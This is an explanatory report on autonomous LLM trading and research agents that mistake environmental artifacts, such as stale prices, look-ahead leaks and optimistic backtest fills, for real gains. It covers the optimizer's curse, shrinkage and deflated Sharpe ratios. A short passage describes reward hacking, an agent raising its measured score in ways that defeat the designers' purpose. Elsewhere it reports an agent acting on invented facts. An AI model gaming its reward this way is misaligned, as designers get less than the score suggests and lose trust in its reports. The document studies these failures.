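# When autonomous agents mistake artifacts of their environment for real opportunities

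## What counts as mistaking an artifact for an opportunity

An autonomous agent is a program that pursues a goal by observing its surroundings, choosing actions and carrying them out, without a person approving each step. Many such agents now run on large language models, and people use them to trade, run experiments and search for strategies that do well on some test. Most of that work is spotting gains. Some gains exist only because of how the environment works or how somebody recorded or scored it. Examples include a price that nobody will honour any more, a dataset that leaks the answer and a simulator that leaves out a charge. An agent that acts on one of these gains nothing or loses. Trading gives the clearest examples, because the gain is money and somebody has to take the other side of the trade.

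### A ten-cent gain that loses two cents

Suppose a prediction market lists a contract that pays one dollar if some event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The contract last traded at 40 cents. An agent reads the news, estimates a 50 percent chance of the event, and so values the contract at 50 cents. It reports a gain of 10 cents per contract.

But 40 cents is a past price, and the trades available to the agent now depend on the order book, the list of all open offers to buy and sell. The highest price any buyer is offering is the bid, here 38 cents. The lowest price any seller will accept is the ask, here 52 cents. The 14-cent gap between them is the spread. An agent that buys immediately pays 52 cents for a contract it values at 50, so it loses 2 cents on average. Selling immediately is worse, because it gets 38 cents and loses 12 on average. The agent's estimate of 50 cents lies between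 the bid and the ask, so none of the open offers gives it a profitable trade.

According to its documentation, the prediction market Polymarket normally displays the midpoint between bid and ask, which here would be 45 cents. If the spread is wider than 10 cents, as it is here, it displays the last trade instead. A person or program reading this contract's displayed price would therefore see 40 cents, even though the last trade is least informative when the spread is wide.

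Instead of paying 52, the agent could leave a bid in the book at, say, 41 and wait. If someone sells to it at 41 and its valuation is right, it makes 9 cents. But the bid may never be filled, and anyone who does sell to it may know something the agent doesn't.

Depth, the number of contracts on offer at each price, also matters. If one seller in the example instead offered 20 contracts at 44 cents and the next seller wanted 53, the agent would earn 6 cents on each of the first 20, or $1.20. An agent that ordered 200 would pay 53 cents for the other 180, lose 3 cents on each, and end up $4.20 down overall. Such a shortage of willing counterparties is called illiquidity.

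Builders usually test a strategy before risking money on it. A backtest does this on past data, and paper trading does it with simulated money at live prices. Both need a fill assumption, a rule for which orders go through and at what price. A backtest that fills every order at the last traded price would record the 10 cents as profit every time it ran. Fill assumptions vary widely. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) fills simulated stock orders at the next day's opening price and charges for costs, including the amount by which a large order moves the market. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe paper accounts that fill at the venue's live reference price with zero slippage, meaning no gap between the price the agent saw and the price it got. A backtest can mislead even if its fills are perfect.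 *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) points out that naive backtests on prediction markets can also mislead through selection effects and overfitting (tuning a strategy until it matches the accidents of past data).

### Apparent edge, real edge, artifact

The *apparent edge* of an action is the gain an agent expects from it, computed from what the agent observes and assumes. The *real edge* is the average gain the action brings in the actual environment, after all costs and reactions. Call them A and R. In the opening case:

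A = 50 − 40 = 10 cents

R = 50 − 52 = −2 cents

An *artifact* is a feature of an environment's workings, records or scoring that produces an apparent edge without a real one. Here the artifact is the old trade price used in place of a current one, and it accounts for the whole 12-cent difference between A and R. An agent mistakes an artifact for an opportunity when it commits money or effort because A is positive, but R is zero or negative and an artifact explains the difference.

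The calculation of R assumes the agent's 50 percent estimate is correct. If the true chance were 45 percent, R would be −7 cents, and the extra 5 cents of loss would come from ordinary bad forecasting. Bad forecasting and mistaking an artifact for an opportunity often occur together, but distinguishing them is useful because a better forecaster would still lose money buying at 52 cents.

"After all costs and reactions" covers fees, the spread, and how other people respond once the agent acts, such as sellers raising their asks or an exchange canceling a trade. The split is often less clean than in the example. An action with an apparent edge of 10 and a real edge of 1 is still worth taking, but at a much smaller size than an edge of 10 would justify. Nobody can look R up, because it is an average over many tries, and an agent usually sees only a few or none before it has to decide.

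### What the agent is doing when it goes wrong

Wang describes a language-model trading agent as a program that, at each decision time, collects prices, indicators and news into a prompt, asks a language model for orders, and sends those orders to a broker or a simulator. Barton and colleagues run two such systems. In one, each agent takes a turn about every five minutes and makes exactly one move (buy, sell or observe). In the other, agents wake at set intervals of between 15 minutes and four hours, or on triggers they have set themselves, and can call ten tools, which are functions for tasks such as looking up data and placing orders. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the process as a loop in which the agent turns data into research and research into orders, then records the results in its own books, which it consults before deciding again.

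The model has no direct access to the market, only to text that other code has put together. If that code writes "price: 40" without the bid, the ask or the time of the trade, the text gives the model little sign of a problem. The loop can also let one bad input affect decisions long after it arrives. Ren and colleagues describe a fictional trade in which somebody alters a headline about the chipmaker Nvidia. The agent reads it on Day 1 and stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive, then acts on that stored belief when it buys shares on Day 3 and more on Day 5.

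A research agent runs a similar loop, but with a score instead of a profit. It proposes a trading rule or a change to a model, writes the code, runs a test, keeps whatever scores well and tries again. Often its only action is to continue with the same approach, so a false gain first wastes computing time and attention. Money may be at stake only later, once someone deploys the result.

### Three questions that sort the cases

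**Does the gain exist outside the record?** A gain passes this test only if someone acting at that moment could have made the trade or got the result. The 40-cent contract fails. So does Wang's example of a dataset that pairs a 16:05 headline with the same day's 16:00 closing price. A backtest that buys at that close is using news that did not exist yet, an error called look-ahead. Barton and colleagues retracted an apparent edge of their own after tracing it to a timestamp artifact.

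**Does the opportunity survive the agent's own action at the size it wants?** The seller with 20 contracts at 44 cents is making a real offer. It is an opportunity for an agent that wants 20 contracts, but an artifact for one that wants 200 from the same order book. Whether the edge is real here depends on how many contracts the agent wants.

**Does somebody else control whether it pays?** A gain can exist, and be as large as it looks, yet still depend on another party's choice or speed. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes how public news that changes an asset's value makes every posted quote stale at once. The first trader to reach the exchange can then "snipe" a quote by trading at the old price before its owner withdraws it. Unlike the 40 cents, a stale quote is a live offer, but only the fastest trader gets the gain, even if the next to arrive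 saw the same price. In other cases, the other party made the offer on purpose and knows more than the agent does. The classical models that Aldridge surveys explain the spread partly as a dealer's protection against customers who know more than the dealer.

### Errors that look similar

A good bet can lose. Buying the contract at 40 cents, if anyone would sell it at that price, loses the whole 40 cents half the time but is still a good trade. People are more often misled by bad bets that win, such as buying at 52 cents, which gains 48 cents half the time but loses money on average. One outcome is therefore very weak evidence about R, whether the bet wins or loses. In *Can AI Reason About Politics?*, a political scientist describes building an agent to suggest bets on the exchange Kalshi. The first real bet was bought at 50 cents and sold above 80, and the builder rightly concluded that "One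 trade proves nothing".

The same account includes an example of an invented fact. The agent's top-ranked bet was on Republicans winning both the House and the Senate in 2026. The market price implied a 20 percent chance, but the agent estimated 52.9 percent because, according to its stated reasoning, the elections had already taken place. The market price was sound, and the large apparent edge came from the agent's false belief. If the agent had read an old, undated article as fresh news, the record would have been partly at fault, and the case would be closer to mistaking an artifact for an opportunity. Invented facts and artifacts also need different remedies. Putting today's date in the prompt fixed most of this agent's confusion about time, but it would not help an agent that reads the last trade as a live offer.

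Reward hacking, in which an agent raises its measured reward in ways that don't serve what the designers wanted to measure, differs in another respect. The agent gets the higher score it expects, while the designers get less than they thought. But the faulty score is itself an artifact when judged by the designers' purpose, so reward hacking overlaps with the subject of this report.

### Knight Capital

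Knight Capital's loss of over $460 million on August 1, 2012 is mostly not a case of mistaking an artifact for an opportunity, though it is a famous failure of automated trading. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US broker's order router contained old code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the function that told this code when a customer's order was complete, and didn't retest it. In July 2012 a technician installing new software missed one of eight servers, and the new software reused a flag that had once switched the old code on. When the market opened, that server began sending orders and had no means of stopping. In about 45 minutes, Knight got 4 million executions from 212 customer orders, leaving it about $3.5 billion long in 80 stocks and $3.15 billion short in 74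 others.

The router was filling customers' orders, though badly. Nothing in this chain estimated a gain, so there was no apparent edge that could have been false.

A smaller incident in the same order fits much better. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test with test data, and on Monday morning one of its market-making desks was still using that data to generate automated quotes. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Market makers post quotes they expect to profit from, so the program almost certainly calculated an apparent edge from the test data. Like the 2012 loss, this one began with an operational mistake, but here the program traded on false information about the market. According to the SEC, Knight had no mechanism to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

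### Mutual funds and the four o'clock price

The opposite hard case is a stale price that really was profitable. Investors in an ordinary US mutual fund buy shares from the fund and sell them back to it at a price based on the value of the fund's holdings. Most funds calculate that price once a day, as of 4 p.m. New York time. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Rules Governing Pricing of Mutual Fund Shares*, an order that arrives before 4 p.m. must get that day's price, and a later order must get the next day's.

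Traders exploited this in two ways, which *How Widespread is Late Trading in Mutual Funds?* (Zitzewitz, 2004) distinguishes. Late trading, which was illegal, meant placing an order after 4 p.m. and still getting the 4 p.m. price, for instance after a company in the portfolio had announced good earnings that evening. Market timing, which was legal when Zitzewitz wrote, meant ordering before 4 p.m. but choosing funds whose holdings had out-of-date prices. Funds full of foreign shares were natural targets because they still used closing prices from exchanges that had closed hours earlier. Late traders didn't need prices that were already out of date at 4 p.m., as *Stale or Sticky Stock Prices* (2006) notes. They could trade on evening news that made an accurate 4 p.m. price out of date.

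On a spreadsheet this looks just like the 40-cent contract, with a gap between an old price and a newer value, but the fund would actually sell at the old price. *Who Cares About Shareholders?* put the returns available from stale fund prices at 35 to 70 percent a year in international funds. The money came from the funds' long-term investors, whose holdings shrank in value each time someone bought in too cheaply. The edge was therefore real, though the definition leaves open whether anyone ought to have taken it.

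Fund companies still had control over the payoff. They could update their stale prices, charge fees for rapid trading, or refuse it. According to Zitzewitz, some of them exempted particular investors from those restrictions in return for compensation. An agent that found the pattern in old fund data and assumed that any buyer could have had those prices would still be making the mistake, because the favoured traders' opportunity depended partly on permission.

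## Why the largest apparent gain deserves the most doubt

An agent usually estimates the gain from many opportunities and acts on those that rank highest. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a trading agent called Raven-Agent fetched 1,544 markets from Polymarket, kept 92 after filtering and picked 12 for closer analysis. Selecting the highest estimates makes them misleading even if each one is sound by itself, and an artifact on the list makes the problem much worse.

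### Choosing the highest estimate

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. Their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three options that are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with normally distributed errors that have mean zero and standard deviation one, so the estimate for any given option is unbiased. The analyst then picks the option with the highest estimate, which is 0.85 on average, and gets zero. If the standard deviation were 10 cents, the average disappointment would be 8.5 cents.

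The bias comes from the picking, because an option with a lucky error is more likely to finish on top. The proof is short. Call the chosen option k and the truly best option m, and write V for an estimate and μ for a true value. Then

V_k − μ_k ≥ V_k − μ_m ≥ V_m − μ_m

The first step holds because no option is worth more than m, and the second because no estimate is higher than k's. The last quantity is the error on one fixed option, which averages zero. So the disappointment, V_k − μ_k, averages zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that it averages exactly zero only if the analyst is certain to pick the best option. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed or independent.

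The disappointment grows with the number of options, but at a slowing rate. For options of equal value, it is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With 30 options, it is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

Equal options are the worst case, since even perfect estimates couldn't separate them. Smith and Winkler also tried three options worth −Δ, 0 and +Δ, again with a noise of one. The disappointments they published for this case in 2006 were much too small, and their 2007 *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* replaced them. Ben-Haim's notes still show the old figures.

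| Gap Δ between options | Disappointment printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The old numbers match the result of comparing the winning estimate with the value of the best option, but the estimate should be compared with the value of the option actually chosen. The mistaken comparison leaves out the value lost by choosing the wrong option, which accounts for 0.32 of the 0.54 when the gap is one.

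Picking the option with the highest estimate adds less bias when the estimates' errors are correlated. Suppose two options have the same value, and each estimate is equally likely to be a dollar too high or a dollar too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the winner's estimate is 50 cents too high on average. If both estimates always err in the same direction, choosing between them adds no bias. Variants of one idea tend to share errors, so an agent that tests a hundred of them has fewer than a hundred independent chances to mistake an error for a gain.

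All of this assumes unbiased estimates. An artifact such as a leaked answer or a dead price pushes an estimate up before any choosing starts, and the optimizer's curse then comes on top. (The winner's curse in auctions has a similar structure.)

### Shrinking an estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy reading and combine it with what the agent knew beforehand. Suppose real edges in some kind of market average m and have a standard deviation of τ, while the agent's readings add noise with a standard deviation of σ. If both are normal, the average real edge behind a given reading is

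m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (reading − m)

This is the standard weighted average of prior and data, derived in textbooks such as *Bayesian Inference*. With m = 0 and both τ and σ at 2 cents, the fraction in brackets is one half, so a reading of 10 cents gives an estimated edge of 5 cents. If the prior is right, this estimate is free of the optimizer's curse. It is already the average true value across all cases with the same readings, and the agent chooses using only those readings, so the choice adds no bias.

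If every reading has the same noise and the same prior, shrinkage never changes the ranking, because each reading moves the same fraction of the way towards m and 10 cents stays ahead of 8. Andrew Gelman (2026) therefore argues in *The optimizer's curse* that the problem is the optimistic valuation, not the decision. But a trader also uses the valuation to set the stake. Under the Kelly rule, which maximizes the long-run growth of a bankroll when the odds are known, the fraction to stake on a contract with price q and true probability p is (p − q)/(1 − q). At a price of 50 cents, an edge of 10 cents means staking 20 percent of the bankroll, and an edge of 5 cents means staking 10 percent. Shrinkage can also cancel a trade. If the average trade in some market loses 3 cents to the spread, then m = −3, and a reading of +2 implies a real edge of −0.5.

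When some measurements are noisier than others, correcting for the noise can change which option the agent should choose. Keep m at 0 and τ at 2, and suppose a contract in a busy market reads 6 cents with a noise of 1, while a contract in a thin market reads 10 with a noise of 4. The first shrinks to 4.8 cents and the second to 2.0, so the agent should choose the first. Laird and Louis found that the corrected order can differ from the raw one in ranking problems generally, because the amount of shrinkage depends on how precise each measurement is. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave a randomly generated example. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled exactly. Nine others hold 45 each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest of those labels reads 60, so choosing the box with the highest label yields 45 coins instead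 of 50.

The formula has no term for the number of options. Senn (2008) notes that the shrinkage grows with the noise but does not depend on how many treatments a researcher examined. A larger search still leads to more disappointment because its highest reading tends to be higher. With τ and σ both at 2 cents, the best of 10 readings averages about 4.4 cents, and the real edge behind it averages 2.2. For the best of 100, those averages are 7.1 and 3.5. On average, the longer search finds a better trade but overstates its edge by more. If no real edges exist, τ is zero, and the longer search only increases the overstatement.

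### Doubt that grows with the size of the gain

So far, a reading of 10 cents gets the same percentage discount as a reading of 4 cents. That changes if some readings are artifacts. Suppose real edges still have a standard deviation of 2 cents around zero, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 cents in ordinary readings but 20 cents in the 5 percent that are artifacts. The agent can't tell which readings are artifacts.

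Ordinary readings have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 cents, so a reading of 10 cents is about 3.5 standard deviations from the mean and very rare. Artifact readings have a standard deviation of √(2² + 20²) = 20.1 cents, so a reading of 10 is unremarkable. Artifacts make up 5 percent of all readings, but by Bayes' rule they make up 77 percent of readings around 10 cents. The expected real edge is 5 cents if the reading is ordinary and about 0.1 cents if it is an artifact. The weighted average is 0.23 × 5 + 0.77 × 0.1, or about 1.2 cents.

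| Reading (cents) | Chance that it is an artifact | Implied real edge (cents) | Implied real edge if there were no artifacts (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 27% | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 77% | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 0.15 | 7.5 |

The implied edge peaks at about 3.1 cents, for readings a little above 7, and then collapses. An agent choosing between apparent gains of 8 and 15 cents should take the 8. (Past 14 cents or so the implied edge creeps up again, by about a hundredth of a cent for each extra cent of reading, which is too little to matter.)

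The result depends mainly on the assumption that large artifacts are much more common than large real edges. In this example, a real edge of 10 cents is five standard deviations out, so it almost never happens. The exact share of artifacts matters less. If it falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, the implied edge at a reading of 10 cents rises to about 3.1 cents, but at a reading of 15 cents it stays at 0.15 cents. The result changes if 5 percent of opportunities are artifacts and another 5 percent are real jackpots, whose true edges have a standard deviation of 20 cents. A reading of 15 cents then implies a real edge of 7.5 cents, because it is about as likely to be a jackpot as an artifact. Stale mutual fund prices were a jackpot of this kind, and an agent certain that large gains are always false would have missed them. In such a market, checking a large reading is very valuable.

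### What happened to Raven-Agent's largest edges

Raven-Agent traded on Polymarket with real money. Wang and colleagues used its archived decisions to compare five rules for turning forecasts into bets, applying each rule to the same markets, prices and probability estimates. The intervals below come from a bootstrap, which redraws the trades at random 10,000 times to measure how much the result varies.

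| Rule | Trades | Total staked | Return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every positive edge | 58 | $580 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| Stake proportional to the edge | 58 | $580 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 on every edge above five points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| $10 on trades that pass Raven-Agent's checks | 42 | $420 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
| Raven-Agent's checks and its own stakes | 42 | $820 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

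The first two rules made the same 58 trades with the same total stake. They differed only in how they divided that stake among the trades, so the trades with large apparent edges must have done far worse than the rest. No single trade accounts for the loss, which stays between 51.6 and 58.0 percent when any one trade is dropped.

The forecasts had a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, of 0.329 on the resolved markets, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50 percent" every time. Bad forecasting therefore caused some of the loss, and the replay doesn't show how much came from artifacts. Either cause creates the same problem for an agent deciding how much to stake, because its largest apparent edges were where it disagreed most with the market, and the market was usually right.

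In one archived trade, from March 20, 2026, the market price implied a 65.4 percent chance that crude oil would settle at $100 or more by the end of the month. Raven-Agent estimated 18 percent and proposed buying "No" at 34.6 cents, for an apparent edge of 47.4 points and an estimated monthly return of 950 percent. One of its main reasons was a note on the event page that mentioned oil at "70+". The market price would be absurd if oil were in the 70s with 11 days left, so a simpler explanation is that the note was out of date. The agent's log also recorded a mismatch between the order book and the price in its snapshot.

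Ignoring small edges, a common safeguard, barely helped. The five-point filter removed ten trades that had together lost $17 of the $100 staked. Ten trades are too few to say much about small edges, but a minimum edge can't protect against an error that appears among the largest edges. Raven-Agent's own checks, which reject trades for stale data, low confidence, thin liquidity or too much exposure to one event, removed 16 trades that had lost about $42 of the $160 staked.

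The last row of the table seems to weaken the case against large edges. Raven-Agent stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount, subject to caps, so it also bets more when its edge is larger. On the same 42 trades, this turned a small loss into a gain. One explanation, which fits the artifact example, is that a larger reading deserves a larger stake again once the checks have removed the most suspicious readings. Another is that the Kelly formula stakes more on expensive contracts for the same edge. For a 10-point edge, the full Kelly stake is 12.5 percent of the bankroll at a price of 20 cents and 50 percent at 80 cents. The replay can't separate these two explanations.

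Forty-two trades is also a small sample. The bootstrap treats them as independent, although contracts on related events tend to win or lose together. The archive matches only 18 decisions with observed fills, so much of the replay relies on recorded prices. Wang and colleagues also ran a replay of 132 trades, 90 of them from an earlier deployment. With $10 staked on each, the 132 trades returned 5.9 percent, with an interval from −4.5 to +16.1 percent. This larger replay includes only trades that Raven-Agent selected, and it omits the agent's stakes because the earlier deployment had a bankroll about a hundred times larger. It therefore tests neither the 55.5 percent loss nor the 15.9 percent gain. The loss is better supported than the gain because its interval is far from zero and its comparison with flat stakes is so clean.

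### The best of a hundred backtests

A research agent runs into the optimizer's curse when it picks the option with the best test score. Trading strategies are usually scored by the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns, normally stated per year. An agent that backtests a hundred worthless strategies will get Sharpe ratios scattered around zero, and the best of them will look like a discovery. If the agent then refines that strategy and tests it again, the overfitting gets worse.

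Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for this by first working out how good the best result would look through luck alone:

threshold = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

N is the number of strategies tried and V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve, e is about 2.718 and γ is about 0.577. The part in square brackets approximates the highest of N standard normal draws, so this is Smith and Winkler's calculation again. It gives 1.57 for ten trials, close to their 1.54, and 2.53 for a hundred. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

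Φ[(SR − threshold) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4)]

where SR is the strategy's Sharpe ratio per period, with the threshold on the same scale, T is the number of returns, and γ₃ and γ₄ are their skewness and kurtosis, which measure lopsidedness and extreme values. The result lies between 0 and 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.95.

Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, applied this to an agent running on GPT-4.1 that searched for strategies in US stocks. After 102 recorded trials, its best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 over 2017–2021, against 1.15 for holding the stocks. That was 0.48 above the luck threshold of 1.21. Over five years of data, this gap is roughly 0.48 × √5 = 1.07 standard errors, which gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86, short of 0.95. On data from 2022 to 2025 that the search had never used, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18,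 and it returned 4.7 percent in total while holding the stocks returned 40.8 percent.

A follow-up, *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), makes the threshold part of the search, so a strategy has to beat the luck expected from all the trials so far. With this rule, 36 of 37 searches reported no discovery, while all 16 searches without it reported a strategy. None of the selected strategies, with or without the rule, had a later Sharpe ratio clearly different from zero. The hundred or so trials in a full search contained only about six to eight independent streams of returns, because the agents kept proposing variations on a few ideas. Counting all hundred therefore sets the threshold somewhat too high.

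A strict threshold will also reject some real edges, since a strategy can fail the test because the evidence is too weak, even if its edge isn't zero. The later Sharpe ratios in Gençay's follow-up were uncertain by about 0.9 either way, so those tests could rule out only large edges. Gençay also didn't plant a real edge to check whether the rule would find it. By the earlier paper's arithmetic, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of new data to stand out from chance.

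Passing two rounds of tests doesn't guarantee that a gain is real either. In *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026), a language model proposed a rule for selling options on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index, on Mondays and Tuesdays. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.94 on the first set of data and 3.34 on the second. On a third set, which the system let each candidate use only once, it was 0.26. The rule came from the model's thirteenth run, and the second set had only 43 trades.

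Deflating a Sharpe ratio corrects for luck but doesn't detect artifacts. Gençay planted a strategy that used the next day's return, and it had a Sharpe ratio of about 35 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00, a perfect score. The reasoning behind the 15-cent reading works better here than the formal test. A strategy almost never reaches 35 without leaked data but easily does with it, so Gençay advises anyone who sees a two-digit Sharpe ratio to suspect the data. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) notes that a strategy can also pass every correction for repeated testing and still owe its score to the backtesting software.

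### Where the prior comes from

Shrinkage requires a prior, some idea of how large real edges usually are, and an agent in a new market may not have one. Ben-Haim raises this problem after presenting Smith and Winkler's solution. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, raises a similar concern about rough estimates of how much good a charity does. If the prior is a guess, the corrected number may be no more trustworthy than the raw one.

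An agent that takes its readings at face value is still using a prior. In the shrinkage formula, the fraction approaches one only as τ goes to infinity, which treats a real edge of 50 cents as no less likely than one of 1 cent, and hardly anyone who has traded believes that. A rough prior is usually an improvement. If τ and σ are both 2 cents but the agent thinks τ is 4, it shrinks a reading of 10 to 8. That is too optimistic, since the correct estimate is 5, but it is closer than 10. If the agent instead thinks τ is 1 cent, it shrinks the reading to 2 and might skip a good trade.

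An agent can estimate the prior from past data. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) does this for scientific studies, using a large collection of similar studies to estimate how strong real effects tend to be relative to the noise. A trading agent could use a log of its past readings, whose variance is τ² + σ². If their standard deviation is 2.8 cents and the noise is known to be 2 cents, τ must be about 2 cents. The log has to include the opportunities the agent passed up, because otherwise the estimate will have the same selection bias it is meant to correct.

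The objection still largely applies to the largest readings. Whether a reading of 15 cents implies 0.15 or 7.5 cents depends on how often huge gains turn out to be real, and a log of 200 readings with 5 percent artifacts contains only about ten artifacts. An agent can't work that out from its own short record, but it can keep its bets small until it has checked whether the gain is real.

Another method needs no prior. The agent makes two independent estimates of every option, uses the first to choose, and uses only the second to value its choice. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that the second estimate's error still averages zero for whichever option wins, because that estimate played no part in the choice. However, each estimate uses only part of the data, which makes either the choice or the valuation less accurate. Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost accuracy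 by swapping the roles of the two parts, and *Valuing Winners* (2026), an econometrics paper, finds that it performs best when the options are similar. Both estimates also have to be unbiased, and splitting the data doesn't remove the bias from an artifact that affects both parts. For example, Gençay's planted strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 on the data used for selection and 51.5 on the data held back.

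## Prices at which nobody can trade

Price records, especially in thin markets, mix old trades, trades on opposite sides of the spread, and estimated values. This creates artifacts that testing on held-out data would not expose. An agent can copy such a record accurately, calculate correctly, and still find profits that no trade could have collected.

### The last trade and the news

Suppose a contract on an event last traded at 40 cents, and a court ruling then raises the chance of the event to 55 percent. Traders move the bid to 53 cents and the ask to 57, but nobody trades for ten minutes. An agent that reads the ruling and correctly estimates 55 percent sees an edge of 15 cents over the last traded price, but it would have to pay 57 cents to buy, so its real edge is −2 cents.

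The agent's perfect forecast produces the false gain. An agent that missed the ruling would still have estimated 40 percent and seen nothing to buy. So in a market with few trades, an agent that gets better at reading news will find more false opportunities along with the real ones. A backtest then seems to confirm the false ones, because when somebody buys at 57, the recorded price jumps from 40 to 57, and a simulator that fills orders at the last price books a profit of 17 cents.

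### Reversals made by the spread

Suppose a contract is worth 50 cents all day, with a bid of 48 and an ask of 52. Impatient buyers pay 52 and impatient sellers get 48, and they arrive in random order. After a trade at 48, the next one is equally likely to be at 48 or 52, so it averages 50. Prices therefore appear to rise by 2 cents on average after a low trade and fall by 2 cents after a high one. Traders call this bid-ask bounce, and an agent that tests "buy after a fall" will find this pattern in any long stretch of data.

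Richard Roll worked out the size of the effect in a 1984 paper, *A Simple Implicit Measure of the Effective Bid-Ask Spread in an Efficient Market*. If the spread is s, each trade happens at the true value plus or minus s/2. Two successive price changes share the trade in the middle, which counts positively in the first change and negatively in the second. This gives

covariance of successive price changes = −s²/4

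With a spread of 4 cents, the covariance is −4. If the value never moves, the correlation between successive changes is −0.5. Random movements in the value weaken that correlation but do not change the covariance. Roll inverted the formula to estimate the spread from trade prices as s = 2√(−covariance), so the negative covariance that looks like a profitable reversal measures the cost of trading.

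When the bid is 48 cents and the ask is 52, a simulator that buys at the last trade price of 48 and sells at the next trade's price makes 2 cents on average. A real agent that trades immediately buys at 52, sells at 48 and loses 4 cents. The simulated profit disappears if the test uses the midpoint between bid and ask instead of trade prices. A trader who leaves a bid at 48 and an offer at 52 can collect the spread, but only if both orders fill.

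### Prices recorded at different times

Two funds, A and B, hold the same assets and are each worth $100. A trades every few seconds, while B last traded at 2:30 p.m. At 3:00 the market falls by 2 percent. The closing record shows A at $98 and B at $100, and the next morning B's first trade is at $98. If this happens often, A's price will appear to predict B's a day ahead. A backtest can then short B (borrow it and sell it) at $100 and buy it back at $98. But by the close, buyers were already bidding less than $98 for B, and nobody would have paid $100.

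Some lags are real but extremely short. Aldridge notes that the correlation between closely related instruments breaks down over microseconds, which is far too fast for a language model to exploit.

In prediction markets, prices from different times can look like arbitrage, a set of trades that locks in a profit whatever happens. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win, and their Yes contracts last traded at 41, 33 and 21 cents. At those prices, buying all three would cost 95 cents and pay a dollar, but the trades took place at different times, and the current asks are 43, 35 and 24 cents, for a total of $1.02.

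Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, looked for price gaps that someone could have traded. They rebuilt Polymarket's order books for sampled hours in April and May 2026. After every update, they priced whole sets of contracts at the available offers, moving to worse offers when the best ones ran out. Some gaps remained after fees. From separate transaction records covering 32,702 events, they estimate that traders made $1.12 million from such arbitrage.

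Only $32,000 of that came from buying a complete set and waiting for the event to be decided. Almost all the rest came through a Polymarket facility that converts one set of contracts into another. With three candidates, No on A plus No on B always pays the same as one dollar plus Yes on C, and Polymarket lets traders make that exchange before the event is decided. If the two No contracts cost 55 and 70 cents and somebody bids 27 cents for Yes on C, a trader can buy the No contracts for $1.25, convert them, and immediately sell Yes on C to end up with $1.27.

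Polymarket offers no conversion in the opposite direction, and gaps on that side were much more common. These gaps can be worthless even when anyone can trade at the quoted prices. For example, a complete set of Yes contracts that costs 98 cents and pays a dollar in a year gains 2 cents, while the same 98 cents held in cash at 4 percent interest would grow to almost $1.02.

### Smoothed valuations

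Some holdings, such as private loans and buildings, hardly trade at all. Somebody estimates their value each month, usually starting from the previous estimate. Mila Getmansky, Andrew Lo and Igor Makarov modelled the result in 2004, in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge Fund Returns*. They treat each reported return as a weighted average of the true returns in this month and the months before it:

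reported return = θ₀R(this month) + θ₁R(last month) + θ₂R(two months ago)

The weights θ add up to one. If they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a true loss of 10 percent in March shows up as losses of 5 percent in March, 3 percent in April and 2 percent in May. An agent that has learned the pattern can predict April's and May's reports correctly and still not earn anything, because nobody will buy at March's valuation. (The mutual funds that sold and redeemed their shares at old prices were the exception.)

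Smoothing also hides risk. It leaves the average return unchanged but multiplies the variance of monthly returns by θ₀² + θ₁² + θ₂², here 0.38. Reported volatility is therefore 62 percent of the true figure, and a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 appears as 0.81. An agent that sizes its holdings by average return divided by variance, a common rule, would hold 2.6 times as much as it should. Annual returns are more accurate, because most of the delayed losses land in the same year.

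### The agent's own effect on the price

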